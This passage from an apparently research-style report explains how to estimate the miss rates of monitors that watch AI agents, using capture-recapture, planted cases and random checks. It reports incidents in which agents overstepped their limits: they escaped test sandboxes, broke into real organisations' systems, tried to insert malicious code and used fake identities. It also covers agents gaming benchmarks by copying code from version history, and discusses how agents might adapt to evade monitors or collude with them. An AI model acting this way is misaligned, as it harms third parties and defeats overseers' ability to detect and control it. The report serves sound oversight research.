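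Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the human-labelled answers. They start from a flat prior and use the interval that contains the judge's true rate with 75% probability. If people have labelled five failures and the judge flagged four of them, the interval for s runs from about 52% to 89%, so the judge may miss anywhere from 11% to 48% of failures. The range narrows as people label more failures.

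On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. A version that first groups the answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce. These are reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error.

These ranges add no new evidence, because they come from the same human labels as the rest of the calculation. They mainly keep the estimate from reaching implausible values when there are few labels. Shen and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover this double use of the data, and that a narrow but wrong range biases the estimate.

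More judge labels won't remove that bias, and when failures are rare, most of it comes from errors in f. In Shen and colleagues' formula, an error in f has (1 − q)/q times the effect of an equally large error in s, or 99 times when 1% of answers are failures. At that failure rate, a judge with an s of 80% and an f of 5% flags 5.75% of answers. An analyst with few human labels who set s at 81% instead would estimate the failure rate at 0.99%, close to the true 1%. One who set f at 6% instead would estimate it at zero, because false alarms alone would be expected to produce more flags than the judge gave.

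Ranges from outside evidence can also give limits instead of a single estimate. When the judge flags a share w of answers, the earlier formula for correcting a judge's score gives

q = (w − f) / (s − f).

Suppose w is 3%, and earlier tests put s between 60% and 80% and f between 1% and 2.5%. The failure rate is lowest, at 0.6%, when both s and f are at the top of their ranges, and highest, at 3.4%, when both are at the bottom. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching miss rate, 1 − s, gives between about 1,300 and 13,600 missed failures per million answers. If better tests showed that f was no more than 1.5%, the minimum number of missed failures would rise to about 3,800 per million. Such tests take fairly little effort, because f depends only on answers that are not failures, which are easy to find when failures are rare.

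## Auditing monitors of AI agents

A company that monitors its own AI agents can keep every transcript, run several monitors on each one and plant as many test cases as it likes, all of which is harder for an anti-doping agency. But the company may have only a handful of confirmed cases, and its staff may disagree about what counts as one. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about offline monitoring.

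### What OpenAI's monitor covers

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write and run code inside the company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the main figures. The monitor uses the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full record of a session, called a trajectory, which includes user and developer messages, the agent's replies and written reasoning, its tool commands, and the tools' output. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, the monitor categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts staff, who see only the sessions it flags.

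In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were provoking misbehaviour to test the system (red-teaming). No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Less than 0.1% of traffic is outside the monitor's coverage. If "tens of millions" of trajectories means 20 million, about one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, and up to 20,000 were not covered. At the same rate, the uncovered trajectories would have added about one alert at most. However, they come mainly from bespoke or local setups, where the rate may be different.

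If a monitor raises no top-level alerts, we can put an upper limit on the number of severe cases only if we know the monitor's sensitivity to them. The table assumes that each severe case has the same chance of triggering a top-level alert. It gives the largest number of severe cases that would still have at least a 5% chance of triggering no top-level alerts.

| Chance that a severe case triggers a top-level alert | Most severe cases compatible with no alerts |
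|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

This calculation does not use the number of trajectories. Tens of millions of trajectories without an alert make severe cases look rare as a share of traffic, but they give no information about the first column. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming.

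### Employee reports as a second detector

Tarre reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. With employee reports as the second detector, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the monitor's miss rate is therefore zero. If the monitor and the employees detect true cases independently, the reports are a fair test of the monitor, and the only error left in the estimate is chance.

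OpenAI doesn't say how many reports its claim is based on, so readers can't tell how large that chance error is. Suppose investigators confirmed 200 real cases among the monitor's alerts. By the exact limit given earlier for short comparison lists, five reports would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%, or about 164 missed cases. With 59 reports, the limit would be 5%, or about 11 missed cases.

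The same numbers give an estimate of the employees' sensitivity. If they reported 5 of the monitor's 200 cases, they noticed 2.5% of them. GovAI objects to the comparison because the few cases that employees notice are unlikely to be typical of the rest. The next table shows what happens when employees notice only obvious cases.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 150 | 200 |
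| Monitor catches | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Employees report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On both lists | 10 | 0 | 10 |

OpenAI could truthfully make the same claim about this monitor. The estimates would be 80 total cases and a miss rate of zero, but the true miss rate is 60%. The upper limit from ten reports, 26%, is also far too low. If employees reported all 50 obvious cases, the limit would fall to 6%, even though the monitor would still miss 60%.

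If there were many reports, the claim supports the modest conclusion that the monitor catches nearly everything employees notice, so the company would lose little by relying on it for that kind of case.

Readers of OpenAI's account similarly objected that employee reports are a low standard, and asked how the company had tested the monitor against attacks designed to defeat it. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack. He expected the monitor to detect the planning, because current models seem to reason openly and to have little control over their written reasoning. He added that red-teaming the monitor was a high priority.

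This reply replaces the assumption of independence with the assumptions that misbehaviour leaves signs in the written reasoning and that the monitor recognises them. OpenAI has so far found no evidence of motives beyond the agents' tasks, which fits the researcher's view. But much of the basis for that finding comes from the monitor whose miss rate is in question.

Another reader asked why a company that distrusts its latest model would use that model as the monitor. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still favoured the most powerful models, partly because the main problem so far has been agents' fixation on completing the task. He also said that several monitors, including older models, examine every trajectory. Comparing what those monitors catch would give a much larger overlap than employee reports can, although the monitors may miss the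 same cases.

### An agreed definition of a case

Comparing two detectors' lists makes sense only if both detectors are meant to find the same thing. This is easiest to ensure when a reviewer can confirm the behavior from a log, such as an agent opening a file that its user had told it not to open. It is much harder when the detectors look for "misaligned" or "deceptive" behavior.

Suppose employees report 20 incidents and the monitor flags 15 of them. If the other five were clumsy mistakes that the monitor was never meant to flag, its apparent miss rate of 25% is too high. But if staff look at each unflagged report and decide afterwards that it was not misalignment, the miss rate will be zero however poor the monitor is.

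*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) measured how much definitions matter. The researchers gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result for about 15% of calls. They knew the correct result of each call and could see what the model did next. They then audited simple rules that label transcripts automatically.

One rule counted a result as checked whenever the agent repeated an earlier calculation. The rule misses cases where the agent replaces a wrong result without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. For example, if the calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30, the agent may simply carry on with 30. Adeniji and colleagues call this quiet replacement. Depending on the model, it made up between 10% and 85% of the faults for which they could tell whether the agent had used the wrong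 value.

A separate rule flagged quiet replacements. To test it, two annotators judged 60 events without seeing the flags. Thirty were a random sample of the 1,020 events the rule had flagged, and the other 30 came from 2,148 it had not flagged. Adeniji and colleagues weighted each set by the size of the group it came from, as in the Begg-Greenes correction.

| Whose judgments | Rule's estimated miss rate |
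|---|---|
| First annotator | 50% |
| Second annotator | 29% |
| First annotator, without events that the written definition excludes | 17% |

The last row leaves out eight events in which the agent repeated the same calculation. The first annotator counted these as quiet replacements, and the second did not. The rule and the sampled events were the same throughout, so the differences come from what people counted as a case.

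The annotators disagreed on only 3 of 35 events about which number the agent went on to use, but on 18 of 42 about whether it had made a quiet replacement. An auditor should therefore define cases by observable facts wherever possible. Two people who cannot see the monitor's flags should also classify a sample of transcripts before anyone compares the lists. If they often disagree, even a perfect monitor would appear to miss cases.

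### Matching one incident across detectors

A monitor flags individual numbered transcripts, but an employee may report an event, such as a lost file, that involved several transcripts. Auditors can match reports to flags reliably when the report form records the transcript number. Otherwise, overlooked matches make the monitor's miss rate look too high, and false matches make it look too low.

Counting low-severity flags as catches makes false matches likely. If the monitor flags 5% of sessions at any severity, and a report could refer to any of 20 sessions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them was flagged for an unrelated reason. If the monitor flags one session in 20,000, the chance is 0.1%. The auditor should decide in advance what severity counts as a catch. Matching the same reports to sessions from a different month would show how many matches arise by chance.

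The auditor also has to decide whether to count transcripts or incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts six test runs as three incidents, because four of the runs affected the same organisation. A monitor that flagged only one of those four runs would have caught the incident but missed the other three runs. Counting incidents may be better if staff respond to a flag by searching related transcripts, but counting transcripts is better for judging how the monitor handles each one.

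### A stable population of agents

Two monitors that examine the same saved transcripts cover the same population. Employee reports and alerts collected over five months may cover different populations, because companies replace both agents and monitors in that time.

Suppose an older agent and its replacement each produce 100 true cases. The monitor catches 90 of the older agent's cases and 30 of the newer one's, while employees report 40 and 10. If the monitor and employees detect cases independently within each agent, both should catch 36 + 3 = 39 of the same cases. Dividing those 39 by the 50 employee reports gives the monitor an estimated sensitivity of 78% and a miss rate of 22%, when its true miss rate is 40%. The estimated miss rate is too low, despite the independence within each agent, because both the monitor and employees do better on the older agent. It would be too high if employees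 did better on the agent that the monitor handled worse.

Estimating each agent separately removes this error but leaves fewer cases for each estimate, when there are already few. Differences between tasks can matter as much as differences between agents. In Adeniji and colleagues' arithmetic tests, three models repeated a faulty calculation in 41% to 70% of cases, but they never did so when they used the same calculator on chemistry problems.

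A revised monitor also needs new test cases. After reviewing some transcripts, Adeniji and colleagues extended a rule for deciding whether a wrong value had spread. This reduced the number of undecided events for one model from 56 to 6 of 155, with no change in the transcripts. They warn that the revised rule's agreement with the reviewer on the transcripts used to revise it is only an upper limit on its reliability. Similarly, if engineers used employees' reports to improve a monitor, testing the new version on the same reports would make its miss rate look too low. A fair test would freeze the new version and use only reports that arrived afterward.

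Saving transcripts is safer than running the agents again. Adeniji and colleagues gave one model 432 questions twice under identical conditions, with randomness turned off as far as the software allowed. The model was right both times or wrong both times on only 92% of them.

### Confirming the flags

Capture-recapture uses confirmed cases, so OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts could not be used unfiltered. Alerts from red-teaming are planted cases and belong in a separate calculation. If 600 alerts came from red-teaming and another 200 were false alarms, 200 real cases would remain. Including the other 800 would make the estimated total five times as large. It would not change the monitor's estimated miss rate, but including false alarms that only employees reported would raise that rate.

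Confirmation works well when a log or an affected system shows what happened, but less well when investigators have to infer an agent's intention, especially if they can see the monitor's verdict. In the audit by Adeniji and colleagues, the first reviewer could see the automatic labels and accepted all of them in one step for 67 of 90 transcripts. This reviewer agreed with the revised rule on whether the agent had recovered from a fault in all 19 cases that could be compared. Annotators who could not see the labels agreed with the rule in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases. The transcripts were different and the numbers are small, but reviewers who defer to the labels would produce this pattern.

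If investigators defer to a monitor in this way, they will overlook some cases that it passed, and the estimated miss rate will be too low. An auditor can reduce the problem by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding which is which.

A few reviewers may agree with each other and still be wrong. Adeniji and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on whether an agent had checked a result. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The automatic label and the first reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 transcripts, but kappa was only 0.29 because most transcripts contained no check and were easy to agree on. The two other annotators also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. When the trusted check is this unreliable, neither overlap nor random audits can give a dependable miss rate.

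### Monitors with shared training

Monitors from one developer probably learned from similar data and may also receive the same instructions. The measured correlation of 0.43 between two AI-text detectors from one company is a reason to doubt that such monitors' errors are independent, though they could be if each miss had an unrelated cause. Suppose two monitors each catch 70% of true cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. They will share 57% of true cases, instead of the 49% expected if their misses were independent. An estimate that assumes independence will then put each monitor's miss rate at 18% instead of 30%.

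Monitors can also miss the same case because their instructions don't describe what to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) tested the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on an action by an agent assigned to repair a program. The agent had searched the project's version history, which contained the finished repair. Claude called the search "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem when the researchers described the exploit. Adding more monitors with the original instructions would probably not have helped.

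Hodoscope is a differently built detector that needs no list of offences. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each of an agent's actions in general terms, such as "read lines from a source file", without the names of files or projects.
2. A second model turns the summaries into numbers, and the program uses these to place similar actions close together on a map.
3. The program compares groups of transcripts, such as those from different agents on the same test, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others.
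4. People open examples from the highlighted areas and decide whether they are misbehaviour.

Using this method, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the version history, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each.

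Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case. The other two tests in the table had known problems, which Hodoscope rediscovered.

| Test | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | First case, Hodoscope's order | First case, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |
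| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |

Misbehaviour was far more common in these tests than moderate alerts were in OpenAI's traffic. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour confined to a single run may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope also works less well without a comparison group or when all groups misbehave equally often. Since it finds common behaviour more easily than isolated acts, it would be poor at finding one severe case among millions of transcripts.

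To use Hodoscope in capture-recapture, an auditor would have to decide in advance how many actions people will review, because the tool ranks actions without classifying them. The review could yield few cases. Among the first 20 actions, reviewers would find an average of 5.6 clear cases on Commit0 and 1.2 on ImpossibleBench.

Using detectors that work differently doesn't guarantee independence either. If Hodoscope mostly finds unfamiliar offences and the monitor mostly finds familiar ones, the overlap will be too small and the monitor's estimated miss rate too high. If both tend to find frequent and blatant offences, the estimate will be too low. Running both detectors on the same planted cases can show which error is more likely.

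The auditor should also keep the two detectors separate until the count is complete, because giving one detector's finds to the other makes their catches dependent. Such feedback can help or harm a monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several monitors. With thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of honest transcripts, GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36% to 44%, while the sensitivity of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%.

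### Cases that adapt to the detector

An AI agent that has information about its monitor might act to avoid detection, as athletes do, unlike fish and software defects, which don't respond to the particular method used to count them. The assumption that cases do not adapt is more plausible for the over-eager behaviour that OpenAI describes, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task has little reason to consider the monitor.

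When agents adapt to avoid detection, the cases that one detector still catches will often be caught by the others too, so a miss rate estimated from the overlap between detectors will be too low. A miss rate estimated from last year's cases will also be too low for this year's if agents have adapted since. Ordinary transcripts can't rule this out, because monitors don't flag the agents that have adapted successfully. Red-teamers can plant difficult cases and measure how often the monitor catches them, but that doesn't show how often a real agent would attempt anything similar.

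### Incidents found weeks or months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It started on 23 July and within two days had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told to attack a simulated target and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

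The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, about three months before its discovery. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set with internet access that its search had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models in all four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. Anthropic says its usual monitoring was not running during the three incidents it disclosed in July.

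Those three are confirmed late discoveries, but the usual monitor did not miss them, because it never received the transcripts. Counting them as misses would overstate its miss rate. They do count against Anthropic's oversight as a whole.

The July search can itself be treated as a detector. It found three of the four incidents now known, so it missed at least 25% of all incidents. The fourth incident's transcript was not among the 141,006 searched, so reading those more carefully would not have found it. In July the company knew of no missed incidents, so the lower limit would have been zero.

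Anthropic later ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search found no additional cases, but SecurityWeek reports only that it found none "of comparable or greater severity". The counts would differ if the search also found minor cases. According to The Next Web, the same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. Finding four incidents with a common origin is weaker evidence of a thorough search than finding four unrelated ones would be.

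### AISI's review of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had few enough runs to review them all. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

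| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The discovery began on 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. No monitor built for the exercise was running. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then scanned the full set automatically and had experts analyse runs manually.

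If the alert led directly to only one of the 10 runs, the security monitoring missed 90% of them. This figure requires no assumption about independence or extrapolation from a sample. It may somewhat overstate the monitoring's weakness, because staff stopped the remaining runs before it could detect more. It also depends on the unit counted, since most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

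The reviewers may have overlooked a case if they concentrated on transcripts that the automated scan had picked out. If they recognised at least 80% of the affected runs, at most 12 runs were affected. Apart from such errors, the review establishes what happened in these 122 runs. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way elsewhere, partly because AISI had mistakenly led some agents to believe that they could not complete the task within its intended scope.

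### One audit that combines three methods

When a company has too many transcripts to review them all, it can combine overlap, planted cases and random checks so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has saved a million transcripts from one version of an agent over one month.

1. Staff write down what counts as a case and as a flag, and make no further changes to the monitor.
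2. A red team adds 200 planted cases, half obvious and half subtle.
3. The monitor and a differently built second detector process all the transcripts separately.
4. Investigators who don't know which detector raised a flag check every flag from either one.
5. Reviewers read 6,000 transcripts chosen at random from those that neither detector flagged, with 40 further planted cases hidden among them.

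Investigators confirm 120 real cases from the monitor and 50 from the second detector, with 40 on both lists. The monitor therefore missed the 10 cases that only the second detector found, so its miss rate is at least 10 in 130, or 8%. If the detectors are independent, they both missed another 20 cases, so the monitor missed 30 of 150, or 20%.

The planted cases provide evidence about whether the detectors are independent.

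| | Obvious | Subtle | All planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| Monitor only | 38 | 36 | 74 |
| Second detector only | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 2 | 54 | 56 |

Across all planted cases, the odds ratio between the detectors is 61 × 56 / (74 × 9), or about 5.1. The company multiplies the 20 cases by this odds ratio, as in Lum and Ball's correction for police killings. This raises the estimated number of cases that both detectors missed to about 103, and the monitor's estimated miss rate to 113 in 233, or 48%.

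This correction assumes that the detectors depend on each other equally strongly for planted and real cases, which is a weaker assumption than equal miss rates. It also isn't very sensitive to the red team's choice to make half the planted cases subtle. The odds ratio would be 4.7 and the miss rate 46% if a quarter of real cases were subtle, and 3.7 and 41% if three-quarters were. Chance matters more, since three more cases on both lists would lower the estimated miss rate from 48% to 37%, and three fewer would raise it to 58%.

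Suppose reviewers find no real cases in the 6,000 random checks and recognise 30 of the 40 hidden ones. Allowing for the quarter they overlook, up to about 670 cases could remain among the transcripts that neither detector flagged. Adding the ten known misses puts the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate at about 85%.

| Evidence | Monitor's miss rate |
|---|---|
| Cases found only by the second detector | At least 8% |
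| Overlap, assuming independence | 20% |
| Overlap, corrected using planted cases | 48% |
| Random checks | At most 85% |

The random checks cannot distinguish between the two middle estimates. Even with 103 cases missed by both detectors, the reviewers would find none about 63% of the time. The checks make a much larger number unlikely, even counting cases of a kind that nobody thought to plant, provided the reviewers would recognise them. Reducing the upper limit to 60% would take about 23,500 checks with no cases found.
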